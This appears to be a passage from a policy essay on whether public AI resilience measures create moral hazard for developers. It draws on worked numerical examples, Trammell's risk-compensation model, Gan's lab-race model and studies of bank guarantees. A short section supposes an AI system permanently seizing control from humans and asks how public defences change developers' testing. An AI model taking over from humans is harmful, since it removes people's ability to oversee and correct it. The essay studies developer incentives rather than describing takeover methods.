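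These cases show that shared fate is an unreliable source of caution, but they don't show that public resilience makes developers careless. The overconfident founder would be just as reckless without it, and the executive who is racing a rival might be too. Resilience may also weaken the caution that comes from shared fate, through risk compensation, because someone who holds back out of fear for their family has less to fear once the country has better vaccines and protective equipment.

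### Defences against everyone else

Society may need these defences however careful the leading developers are, because capabilities spread. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They also cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply strip the safeguards from models they can download. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. If a criminal can get a capable model from dozens of sources, hospitals would still be exposed even if OpenAI and Google were perfectly careful.

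The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access to dangerous capabilities delays their spread only briefly. To restrict them for longer, governments would have to control which models anyone could release. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in defence, and their main precedent is the software that searches other software for flaws. For years such tools have worked at a scale no human can match, and attackers could download them for free. But defenders could too, and they had better access to the systems they were protecting, so the tools mostly helped defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites.

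Jackson also argues from national self-interest that AI accidents will probably become a normal part of life, so the country that gains most from AI won't necessarily be the one that develops it first. If AI brings a country benefits worth 100 a year and accidents that cost it 95, it gains 5. A rival with the same benefits but 5 percent lower accident costs gains almost 10, and in time it will overtake a country that had a head start. Jackson therefore wants companies, local governments and infrastructure operators to prepare for AI accidents, for example by keeping manual systems that still work when the AI fails.

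The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise recommends resilience as an extra layer of protection, partly because some risks arise from interactions that no developer controls. It also describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested", which gives developers reason not to rely on them.

These authors say very little about moral hazard. Bernardi and colleagues come closest, though they never use the term. In a statement on their paper's possible adverse effects, they worry that readers will take it as a reason to neglect controls on the models themselves, and they write that successful adaptation should not leave developers free to make risky deployment decisions. They don't explain what would prevent that.

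Kapoor and Narayanan don't mention moral hazard, and they count it in resilience's favour that it "does not impose costs on AI companies". That is a fair point against licensing and bans on release, the policies they compare it with. But critics of implicit guarantees complain about this kind of protection, which firms get without paying for it.

Jackson doesn't discuss moral hazard either, and goes further in describing how resilience could speed up development. The paper argues that resilience, as a hedge against the risks of advanced AI, would "support national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability". This is close to what the critics predict, but Jackson presents it as an advantage. Jackson also expects resilience to counteract a race to the bottom in AI safety, but doesn't consider whether faster racing might undo some of that effect. The paper does recommend liability and insurance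 rules that would give companies a reason to become more resilient, and suggests the federal backstop for terrorism insurance as a possible model for the very largest losses.

All of these authors were mainly asking whether society needs better defences, and they make a strong case that it does. That doesn't settle whether the defences have side effects. Society needs them whoever the developers are, and developers may still take fewer precautions because the defences exist. Frontier developers also affect how much resilience society needs, and how soon, since they usually reach new capabilities first. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release their models in stages so that society has more time to adapt. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) argues that companies that deploy AI agents also increase society's vulnerability. These companies decide how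 much autonomy an agent has by default and which safeguards it comes with.

The spread of AI capabilities is a much better argument against withholding public defences. A government that left hospitals unprotected to keep five developers cautious would also leave them unprotected against criminals with downloaded models and careless developers abroad, so even someone who takes the moral hazard seriously should look for a different remedy.

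### A resilience fund that owns part of a developer

One possible remedy is for developers to pay for the defences, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, might look like an early example. In 2026 it set out a programme for what Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls AI resilience. His *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four initial areas: protection against engineered pandemics, cyber defence for organisations that can't afford much of their own, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The Foundation was then finalising more than $130 million in grants, and it expects to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research together in the years ahead.

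Zaremba doesn't discuss moral hazard, but the essay's historical examples are relevant to it. Fire departments, hydrants and building codes made cities safer from fire. Insulated wires, independent testing and the National Electrical Code made electricity safer. In both cases, what Zaremba calls resilience included rules for the people who built and wired the buildings. This history supports combining public protection with duties on those who create the danger, rather than relying on public protection alone.

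The Foundation's money comes from its shares in OpenAI, which were worth about $130 billion when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The first $130 million in resilience grants would be about 0.1 percent of that stake. OpenAI's other owners may not be paying for these grants. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit previously held most of the claim on OpenAI's profits and gave up more in the reorganisation than it received. If that is right, the stake is only part of what the nonprofit already had, and it puts no new burden on the developer.

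Even a generous contribution of this kind wouldn't give OpenAI much reason to be careful, because the amount doesn't depend on the risks OpenAI takes. The company doesn't hand over more shares if it skips two months of testing. The Foundation's control of the company could matter more, because an owner that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it, and the Foundation could in principle insist on longer tests.

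But the Foundation also has a financial reason not to. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, has written that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI wants the Foundation to diversify its assets in case the AI bubble bursts. A catastrophe that OpenAI caused could wipe out much of the fund just when victims needed it. Diversifying would make the money safer, but the Foundation would then lose less from an accident at OpenAI and so have a weaker financial reason to prevent one.

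The arrangement also lets people tied to a developer choose which dangers to spend money on and who works on them. Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate the safety of AI models. If the Foundation pays for them, their money will come from a fund whose value depends on OpenAI, one of the companies they evaluate. That would give them a reason to go easy on OpenAI, though they might not. Others in the field have the same problem. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, and its next wave of money depends on the stock-market listings of AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

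The Straits Times reported that in September 2026 OpenAI also committed $1 billion to cyber defence for essential services, starting in the United States. Because the money comes from the company, this is closer to a developer covering its own costs. But OpenAI chose the amount, and part of the help consists of AI tools, which could turn some recipients into customers.

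## How a backstop changes a developer's incentives, with numbers

The effect of public resilience on a developer's incentives depends on what the public money buys and how much the developer has to lose, so critics and defenders of resilience can both be right. A small calculation shows when each is right.

A developer that considers only its own finances takes a precaution if it costs less than it saves. The saving is the fall in the probability of an accident, multiplied by the loss the developer would bear. That loss can't exceed what the developer owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gave the standard account of this limit. A person with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care, and above that level they take more care as their assets increase.

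### One precaution and several backstops

Suppose a fictional developer could run two more months of tests before releasing a model. The tests would cost $5 billion, including lost sales, and cut the probability of a catastrophic accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. An accident would do $3 trillion of harm, but the developer could lose at most $800 billion, the full value of its owners' stake.

Without the tests, the developer expects to lose 16 (2 percent of 800). With them it expects to lose 8. The tests save it 8 and cost 5, so it runs them. They cut expected harm, the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do, from 60 (2 percent of 3,000) to 30 (1 percent). The tests are therefore worth 30 to society but only 8 to the developer, which runs them only if an accident would cost it more than 500, since 1 percent of 500 is 5, the cost of the tests.

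The table shows how different backstops change the decision. It leaves out what each backstop costs the public.

| Situation | What the tests save the developer | Does it test? | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | 8 | Yes | 30 |
| Emergency response limits the harm to 1,500 | 8 | Yes | 15 |
| Emergency response limits the harm to 400 | 4 | No | 8 |
| Cyber defence blocks half of accidents | 4 | No | 30 |
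| Developer believes cyber defence blocks half, but it blocks none | 4, as the developer sees it | No | 60 |
| A rescue means shareholders lose only 300 | 3 | No | 60 |
| No backstop, and the developer has only 400 to lose | 4 | No | 60 |
| Cyber defence blocks half, and the developer has only 400 to lose | 2 | No | 30 |

Defenders of resilience are most clearly right about emergency response. If emergency response halves the harm from an accident to 1,500, the developer would still lose all of its 800 in an accident, so it keeps testing and expected harm also halves. If emergency response limits the harm to 400, the developer would owe only 400 and stops testing, as the critics would predict, but expected harm still falls from 30 to 8. Stopping is also the right decision for society here, because testing would cost 5 and reduce expected harm by only 4.

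Critics have a much stronger case when the public measure prevents accidents. If cyber defence blocks half of them, the probability of an accident is 1 percent without the tests and 0.5 percent with them. The tests now save the developer only 4, so it drops them, and expected harm stays at 30. The public has paid for a defence and is no safer, while the developer has saved 5. This time dropping the tests is bad for society, because they would still have reduced expected harm by 15.

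If the developer kept testing, halving the harm from each accident would be as good as halving the number of accidents, but the two affect its decision about testing differently because it could never pay for most of the harm. Emergency response that cuts the harm from 3,000 to 1,500 removes only harm that other people would have borne, so the developer would still lose its 800 in an accident. Cyber defence makes that loss less likely. For a developer whose accidents could do far more damage than it can pay for, medical stockpiles and repair crews may therefore weaken caution less than measures that stop attacks.

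A weaker cyber defence can be worse than none. If the defence blocks 30 percent of accidents, the tests still save the developer 5.6, so the developer runs them and expected harm falls to 21. If it blocks 40 percent, the tests save only 4.8, so the developer drops them and expected harm rises to 36. The developer stops testing at 37.5 percent, and society is worse off than with no defence if the defence blocks between 37.5 and 50 percent of accidents. A real developer has many precautions with different costs, so it would probably drop them one by one and expected harm would change less abruptly.

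False confidence in a public defence does more damage. If the developer believes the defence blocks half of all accidents when it blocks none, the developer drops the tests and expected harm doubles to 60. If the defence does block half but the developer doesn't know about it, the developer keeps testing and expected harm falls to 15. A government therefore has good reason not to exaggerate what its defences can do.

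A developer with only 400 to lose never ran the tests, because they would have saved it only 4. Cyber defence that blocks half of its accidents cuts expected harm from 60 to 30 without making the developer any less careful. The same is true of a careless developer abroad that no court can reach.

The effect of victim relief on the developer's incentive to test depends on which damages the relief covers. If the state pays only the 2,200 that the developer could never have paid, an accident still costs the developer 800, so it keeps testing. If public relief replaces most of the damages and the developer owes only 400, it stops testing. Expected harm is then 60, compared with 8 when emergency response reduced the developer's bill to the same 400.

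### A rescue works like an option

If the government bails out the company after an accident and the shareholders lose only 300, the tests reduce their expected loss by 3. The company therefore stops testing, and expected harm rises to 60.

Merton (1977), in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees*, showed how to price such protection as a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price even if its market price has fallen. Acker and Jacewitz, in *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, explain that guaranteeing a firm's debts is in effect a promise to buy the firm's assets for the amount it owes.

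A hypothetical bank has assets of 100 and guaranteed debts of 90. If it invests cautiously, its assets will end up worth either 110 or 90, with equal chances. Its shareholders get 20 or nothing, an average of 10, and the guarantor never pays. If it invests riskily, its assets will end up worth either 130 or 70, again with equal chances. The shareholders get 40 or nothing, an average of 20. When the assets fall to 70, the guarantor pays the missing 20, so the guarantee costs it 10 on average. The assets are worth 100 on average either way, so the shareholders' average gain of 10 from the riskier investment comes entirely from the guarantor.

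The guarantee becomes more valuable as the bank's own capital shrinks. If the bank owed 95 instead of 90, the risky investments would cost the guarantor 12.5 on average.

Acker and Jacewitz used Merton's method to estimate the cost of guaranteeing four stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Their estimates ran from almost nothing to nearly 13 cents per dollar a year, depending on the issuer and the date, and were higher when prices swung more and when issuers held less capital. Because an implicit guarantee is free, it is worth most to the firms that take the most risk. It can also make those firms grow. *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply* builds Merton's option into a model of banking, in which underpriced insurance acts as a subsidy and riskier banks take in more deposits.

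Merton's guarantee protects lenders, but a failed bank's shareholders can still lose everything. The AI developer's rescue is more generous because it leaves shareholders with 500 of their 800. In effect, they have an option to sell their ruined company to the state for 500. That option is worth 10 if they skip the tests (2 percent of 500) and 5 if they run them. The tests still save 8 in accident losses, but they also reduce the option's value by 5, which leaves the 3 shown in the table.

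Shareholders can't always count on a rescue. Panageas (2009), in *Bailouts, the Incentive to Manage Risk, and Financial Crises*, points out that an implicit guarantee gives shareholders a reason to take more risk, but that rescuers may refuse to help if the risk grows too large. If the developer's shareholders think the chance of a rescue is 50 percent, they expect an accident to cost them 550, and they keep testing. They stop only if they think the chance of a rescue is above 60 percent.

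A rescue could encourage developers to be careful if the government offered it only to those that had run the tests. A developer that skipped the tests would expect to lose 16, and one that ran them would expect to lose 3 (1 percent of 300). The tests would save 13, more than they save with no rescue. But the government would have to know who had tested, and it would have to let a careless company fail even when that was painful.

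### If the developer doesn't have to pay

The example so far has assumed that the developer pays for every accident until its money runs out. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish two ways in which liability fails to make people careful: the victims may never get the injurer into court, or the injurer may be unable to pay the damages. The first could easily happen with AI, because the victims of a cyberattack might be unable to prove which model the attackers used.

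Suppose the developer thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the courts would make it pay. It then expects an accident to cost it 400, so it doesn't test. Public cyber defence is as useful as it was with the poorer firm. The developer would also skip testing at any other chance below 62.5 percent.

The incentive to test also depends on the kind of liability. The calculation assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the tests, running them removes the whole expected liability of 16 instead of half of it. The developer would then keep testing even if cyber defence blocked half of accidents, because the tests would still save it 8. Expected harm in that case would fall to 15. The developer would also keep testing if a rescue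 limited its loss to 300, because the tests would save it 6.

Shavell shows more generally that limited assets reduce caution less under negligence than under strict liability. But this depends on courts knowing which tests a careful developer would have run, which is difficult with a new technology. It also applies only to losses from damages a court awards, because customers may leave after an accident even if the court finds that the developer did nothing wrong.

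Whether real developers could pay for an accident depends on its size. Trout considered a liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Using 2025 figures, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay it, that it would probably bankrupt most of the start-ups, and that OpenAI's position was unclear. Those figures are now well out of date, but even a company that could easily pay $20 billion may be unable to pay for trillions of dollars of harm.

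Trout also notes that the start-ups' assets were mostly intangible, such as algorithms and skilled staff. Such a company might be worth 800 to its owners before an accident and very little to its creditors afterwards. The owners would still have a reason to be careful, because they could lose the 800, but the victims might recover hardly any of it.

### Choosing a more dangerous model

The example so far covers only the developer's choice of whether to test, but the developer can also choose whether to release the model. Without a backstop, releasing it costs the developer 5 for tests and an expected 8 in accident losses, or 13 in total. If cyber defence blocks half of accidents, the developer skips the tests and expects to lose only 8. A model that would earn 10 is now worth releasing when it wasn't before, and its release raises expected harm from zero to 30. This is risk compensation,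 because nobody has taken over any of the developer's losses.

The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, works out a simple model of this effect. People outside an AI lab first do some amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. If the system causes a catastrophe, the lab gets nothing. If it doesn't, the lab gets C + k, where k stands for how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), so it falls as capability rises and improves with safety work. The lab chooses C to make its expected payoff as large as possible:

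expected payoff = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in capability raises the second part by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the first by a proportion of 1/S. The lab keeps going until the two are equal, which happens at C = S − k. (If S is smaller than k, it deploys nothing.) Putting this choice back into the survival formula gives a probability of e^(−(1 − k/S)). If k is positive, as Trammell thinks it usually is, this number falls as S rises. Here are some values with k set at 10:

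| Safety work (S) | Capability the lab chooses (C) | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% |

If the lab had kept capability at 10 when safety work doubled from 20 to 40, the chance of survival would have risen to 78 percent. Instead the lab triples capability, and the chance of survival falls to 47 percent. The lab gains by its own standards, because its expected payoff rises from about 12 to about 19. But for anyone who mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe, the outside safety work has backfired.

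Trammell compares safety work to a fall in the price of capability. The lab accepts a lower chance of survival in exchange for capability, and when safety work reduces the survival it has to give up, it builds more. If k is zero, the added capability cancels the whole safety gain, and survival stays at about 37 percent however much safety work others do. If k is positive, the lab adds even more capability. When S doubles, the lab wants to double C + k, and since k is fixed, C has to more than double. This raises the ratio of C to S, which determines the risk.

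This result depends on the lab always gaining from greater capability. If its gains have a limit, safety work eventually helps. Suppose the lab has no use for capability above 50, which it reaches when safety work (S) is 60. Survival falls to a low of about 43 percent at that point. After that the lab has nothing more to gain by taking risks, so survival rises to 61 percent when S is 100 and to 90 percent when S is 500.

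Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. Hardly anyone would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, so early improvements led to more crashes by making flying worthwhile. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. Similarly, once the fictional developer has dropped its tests, it has no more care to give up, so any further improvement in public defence is a pure gain.

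The lab in Trammell's model does no safety work of its own. If it did, it might also do less when others did more, as the developer in the example does with its tests. Trammell calls this crowding out, and leaves it out of the model to show how strong risk compensation can be by itself. Trammell writes mainly about work that makes AI systems safer, but a public defence that made a catastrophe less likely at every level of capability would have much the same effect in the formula.

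Mistaken beliefs also affect the chance of survival. If the lab always thinks that others have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses C = 2S − k. With S at 20 and k at 10, the chance of survival is then 22 percent instead of 61. Trammell therefore suggests that people who want to reduce risk should prefer safety work that seems less effective than it is.

Trammell thinks it isn't obvious whether risk compensation is a large effect in AI, and added a note to the introduction saying so after a commenter worried that casual readers would assume it was. Risk compensation is strong only if safety concerns are holding developers back a lot. The commenter thought they weren't, and argued that a developer going at full speed has no restraint to give up. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but expected more once systems offered enormous benefits along with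 large risks. If Altman was right in September 2026 that companies would have to slow their releases, there will be more restraint for public defences to weaken.

Trammell also expects the offset to be only partial in most cases, since safety efforts that have been measured usually do make things somewhat safer. Developers take time to respond, and until they do, safety work reduces risk by its full amount. Competition probably makes the offset larger. Trammell's example is NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can make a driver much more likely to win. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model of competing developers and names risk compensation as one reason a safety breakthrough might not make AI safer. Models like these can show which way behaviour might change, but estimating how much people change when someone protects them requires evidence, such as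 the record of banks and flood plains.

### If an AI system took over

If the accident were an AI system permanently taking control from humans, nobody could pay for the damage afterwards, so the hope of a payment couldn't make a developer careless about that risk. Emergency response would help only while people could still stop the takeover.

Measures that actually prevent a takeover, and developers' beliefs about those measures, have the same effects as in the cyber defence case. If a public defence halves the probability of a takeover, the tests save the developer 4 instead of 8, so it drops them. If the developer wrongly believes the defence works, it also drops the tests, and the probability of a takeover doubles from 1 percent to 2 percent.

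*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how far competition can outweigh the fear of a shared catastrophe. In the model, three labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stand to gain, and there is no backstop. Each lab still counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, and finishing first improves its chance of winning the market.

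Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is the risk added up month by month. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce it by 0.083. With no prize to compete for, labs that disliked waiting and ignored the danger to their rivals would accept an extra month for a reduction of only 0.0075. In the race, they refuse a reduction eleven times as large because they could lose the lead by waiting.

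The racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Limiting the share of computing power that every lab puts into capability research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 percent, would cut the risk only to about 54 percent if the labs kept racing.

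Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model can't show how reckless real developers are. It does show that labs could race without any guarantee, even though they would lose everything in a catastrophe. Withholding public defences to keep developers afraid would be a poor way to slow such a race, since the labs already have a great deal to fear and race anyway.

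Confidence in public defences could still make the race somewhat faster, because labs that thought a catastrophe was less likely would see less value in another month of delay. If they were wrong, nobody could make up for the mistake afterwards. Underestimating a working defence would be much less dangerous, because the labs would stay as cautious as before and the defence would still reduce the risk by its full amount.

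## What government guarantees did to risk-taking by banks

Banking offers the best evidence on how much a guarantee changes behaviour, because governments have guaranteed banks for a long time and the banks' accounts show what they did with the money. But cause and effect are hard to separate, because governments often extend guarantees during a crisis. In a simple comparison, guaranteed banks would look riskier even if the guarantees had done nothing. The most useful studies examine guarantees that appeared or disappeared for some other reason, such as a lawsuit or a quirk of state law.

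### How a guarantee makes risk cheap

Banks lend mostly borrowed money. Suppose a bank borrows 90 of every 100 it lends, and its creditors see a 2 percent chance of losing half their money within a year. They will want about 1 percent in extra interest to cover the expected loss. If the bank moves into riskier loans and that chance doubles, they will want about 2 percent, so the bank's owners pay for the added risk. But if the creditors believe the state will repay them, they ask for no extra interest in either case, and the owners keep all the extra income from the riskier loans in a good year.

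Germany's local savings banks once had this kind of protection. The public authorities behind them had to keep them funded, so they could not become insolvent. Commercial banks complained of unfair competition, the European Union took the matter to court, and a July 2001 decision phased out the guarantee. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, followed the savings banks from five years before the decision to five years after.

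Creditors did react, though the evidence from the bond market is weak. The extra interest that savings banks' bonds paid over safe government debt averaged 0.51 percentage points in the twelve weeks after the decision, up from 0.45 in the twelve weeks before. It barely changed for other German banks. The rise is small, and a little odd, because debt that the savings banks had already issued kept its guarantee.

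The change in the savings banks' funding is more convincing evidence. They came to rely more on customers' deposits, which deposit insurance still covered, and less on debt whose holders could now lose money. That debt fell from about 36 to 32 percent of their assets, while other German banks' funding hardly changed. According to a summary from the research institute ZEW, credit ratings fell and funding costs rose at the Landesbanken, larger regional banks that lost the same guarantee.

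Depositors can be just as sensitive to guarantees. Between 1907 and 1917, eight American states passed laws to insure deposits at state-chartered banks. The Supreme Court kept nationally chartered banks out of these schemes, so insured and uninsured banks competed for the same customers. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016) report in *Stealing Deposits* that between 1907 and 1912, state banks' deposits grew by 31 percent relative to those of national banks in the states that adopted insurance early, and by 2 percent in neighbouring states without insurance.

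Nebraska and South Dakota passed deposit insurance laws in 1909, but these had no effect until later legislation set up working schemes, in 1911 and 1916 respectively. Deposits there did not jump unusually until the schemes were running. Calomiris and Jaremski conclude that depositors judged uninsured banks strictly but seemed to ignore the soundness of insured ones.

Investors became less watchful in 2008 without any new law. Hett and Schmidt measured this by comparing the prices of companies' debt and shares. A risky company's debt should react more strongly to bad news about its shares if creditors expect to bear losses. This link weakened after the American authorities rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns, and it almost vanished after Lehman Brothers failed. Lehman's failure did not restore creditors' caution, most likely because a wave of government support followed. The effect was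 strongest for investment banks and large financial institutions, and non-financial companies showed no comparable effect.

### How much more risk the banks took

A bank with cheaper funding can take more risks. The German savings banks evidently did, because they became more careful once the guarantee ended. Gropp and colleagues used the accounts of 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks to score each customer on profits, sales, debts and similar figures, with a higher score meaning a safer borrower. The average score rose by 7.7 percent after the guarantee ended. The banks dropped some of their riskiest customers and were even stricter with new applicants. The average customer's total borrowing fell by 17.5 percent, or about €102,000.

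The remaining customers were safer, yet paid interest rates 0.88 percentage points higher. This suggests that the savings banks had been passing part of the benefit of the guarantee on to local businesses as cheap credit. The banks belonged to local governments and had a legal duty to serve the common good, so they may have been less inclined than privately owned banks to keep the gains. Some of the firms that lost their loans when the guarantee ended may also have been worth lending to.

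The savings banks that had lent to the riskiest customers before 2001 changed the most, which fits the loss of a guarantee better than the general retreat to safer customers that banks often make in a recession, such as Germany's in 2002 and 2003. Gropp and colleagues also compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks, which had never had the guarantee. Measured by profits and capital relative to swings in earnings, the savings banks became safer while the others became riskier.

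The study has some weaknesses. To protect customers' privacy, the data linked each borrower only to a group of five to twelve savings banks. The savings banks' own support fund also announced in December 2003 that it would charge members according to their risk, which could itself have made them more careful. The charges can't explain all of the improvement, because it was already visible between 2001 and 2003, but they may explain part of the further improvement after the announcement.

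The American state schemes show the same behaviour in reverse, because here banks gained protection. Calomiris and Jaremski used records of 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks from 1900 to 1920. They compared changes at insured and uninsured banks in the same state, then subtracted the corresponding difference in neighbouring states. The first comparison removes the effect of local conditions, such as a good harvest in Kansas, and the second removes anything that helped state banks everywhere.

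Insured banks lent out more of their assets, held less cash and kept their capital close to the legal minimum. They took the most deposits where crop prices had risen most during the First World War, and used the money largely for new loans. In effect, they were betting that the high prices would last. When prices fell in the early 1920s, the insurance schemes collapsed and depositors lost money. Member banks funded the schemes and the state did not back them, so they could not survive a general farm crisis.

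States with many small rural banks tended to be the ones that adopted insurance, and they might have had a wilder boom without it. The comparison with neighbouring farm states reduces this problem but may not remove it. Aldunate (2015) used a similar method on three pairs of states, looking only at one year before insurance began and one year after, and found that insured banks gained deposits but did not take more risk or fail more often. Calomiris and Jaremski think the small sample may have distorted that result. Both findings could also be right if depositors move their money within a year but banks take longer to accumulate bad loans.

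### When rescue is only a possibility

The savings banks had an explicit guarantee, while an AI developer could at most expect support. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, estimated the effect of such expectations on risk-taking by German banks between 1995 and 2006. When a bank got into serious trouble, its banking association's insurance fund could inject capital or a healthier bank could absorb it, and no bank could be sure which would happen.

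Dam and Koetter's 2011 working paper, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, covers 3,517 banks. In an average year about 8 percent were in distress, and the funds rescued roughly three quarters of those. Dam and Koetter first estimated each bank's chance of rescue if it got into trouble. They used circumstances that should affect the chance of rescue but not the bank's own lending, such as a coming state election (rescues were less likely before one) or how often troubled banks in that state had received help. They then tested whether banks with a better chance of rescue got into trouble more often.

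In the published version of the paper, raising the expected chance of rescue from well below average to well above it increased a bank's yearly probability of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. That is a rise of more than two fifths, although about nine in ten banks would still have been sound. The gap in expectations was very wide, from a 38 percent chance of rescue to an 89 percent chance in the working paper, so a small change in what banks expected would have had a much smaller effect.

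The estimate is reliable only if those circumstances affect risk solely through banks' hope of rescue. A state with a fragile economy might have had many past rescues and many troubled banks later, regardless of what the banks hoped for. Dam and Koetter control for growth, unemployment and company bankruptcies in each state, and the objection applies less to election dates.

Other banks paid for these rescues, and the study excludes rescues by the government. Moral hazard appeared anyway, because a reckless bank gains as much from its competitors' money as from the taxpayer's. An industry that funds its own backstop therefore still has the problem if careless members pay no more than careful ones.

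Supervisors could weaken the effect, but only with strong measures. When they restricted a bank's managers, blocked appointments or sent in their own officer, the risk caused by hopes of a rescue fell, which lowered the probability of distress by about 0.6 percentage points. Fines reduced this risk by somewhat less. Warnings, which supervisors used much more often, had no effect on it. The result for fines held up under most other measures of risk, but the result for action against managers did not.

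### Banks that looked safer than they were

In October 2008 the US Treasury began buying shares in banks to steady the financial system, and eventually invested $205 billion in 707 of them. In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) studied 521 publicly traded banks, of which 416 applied for this money. The government approved 329 of the applicants. Duchin and Sosyura left out seventeen of the largest banks, partly because regulators seem to have pressed them to take part, but including them hardly changed the mortgage results.

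Approved banks' lending became riskier, but they did not lend more than similar banks that the government had turned down. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with the rejected banks. They also bought more of the riskier securities and held fewer safe ones, such as government bonds.

Meanwhile their main capital ratio, which regulators use to judge how well a bank could absorb losses, improved by 13.6 percent relative to the rejected banks. (A ratio of 10 percent would have become about 11.4 percent.) But their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4 percent. The ratio did not reflect this because banks took most of the extra risk within broad classes of assets that the rules treat alike. For example, if a rule requires the same capital for every ordinary mortgage, a bank can replace a loan of twice the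 borrower's income with a loan of five times the borrower's income without lowering its capital ratio.

Of the 329 banks approved for government money, 51 declined it, and their risk-taking rose by about as much as that of the banks that accepted. Extra capital can't explain the increase at the banks that declined. Duchin and Sosyura think that banks took approval as a sign that the government considered them worth saving, and so thought a future rescue more likely.

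The Treasury generally approved sound banks and rejected weak ones, so the gap in risk-taking between the two groups may partly reflect which banks it chose. A weak bank with no new capital has good reason to retreat in a recession, and part of the gap did come from rejected banks becoming more cautious. To address this, Duchin and Sosyura matched banks with similar finances and used a bank's local ties to members of the House finance committees as a source of approvals unrelated to its health. The pattern remained, but it covers only two unusual years after the crisis. A later study by Del Viva and colleagues, summarised in Esade's *Risky business*, examined banks from 1980 to 2014 and also concluded that bailouts encourage rescued banks to take risks.

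### Guarantees that make a bank more careful

Studies of modern deposit insurance have "uniformly found" that it encourages risk-taking and weakens market discipline, according to a 2016 summary of research on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. But Gropp and colleagues describe the wider evidence on guarantees as far from unambiguous. They point out that a guarantee could in theory reduce risk-taking, because it makes a bank more profitable and so gives its owners more to lose if the bank fails.

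*Bank Bailouts* (Levy Yeyati and Cordella, 1999; journal version 2003) shows in a model that this second effect can outweigh the first. In the model, the central bank commits in advance to rescuing banks only in certain circumstances, such as a severe shock to the whole economy.

A government guarantee can make a bank more cautious if it covers only general crises. Suppose a bank earns 10 a year and has a 10 percent chance each year of being destroyed by a general crisis, however well it is run. It would last about ten years on average, so its future is worth roughly 100 to its owners. They would make a loan that brings in 7 but has a 5 percent chance of ruining the bank in an ordinary year, because the expected loss is only 5. If the state promises to rescue banks in general crises and at no other time, the bank would probably last much longer. Once its future is worth 200, the expected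 loss from the same loan is 10, and the owners refuse it.

The promise works because it covers only disasters the bank did not cause. If the state also rescued the bank from its own bad loans, the owners would go back to making them. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, make a similar argument about contagion. A bank gains little from being careful if another bank's collapse can make it fail too, so protecting it from such collapses can encourage caution. In their model, this benefit is largest when contagion is a serious danger and a rescued bank's owners gain little from the rescue.

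These are results about models, and real governments seldom separate bad luck from bad management so neatly. But Duchin and Sosyura describe a German study by Berger, Bouwman, Kick and Schaeck, which found that banks generally took less risk after receiving capital support. That support was compulsory, went to the weakest banks and came with close supervision. The finding is compatible with Dam and Koetter's result, also from Germany, since a bank may take more risk while it hopes for a rescue and less after getting one on strict terms.

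### The rivals of protected banks

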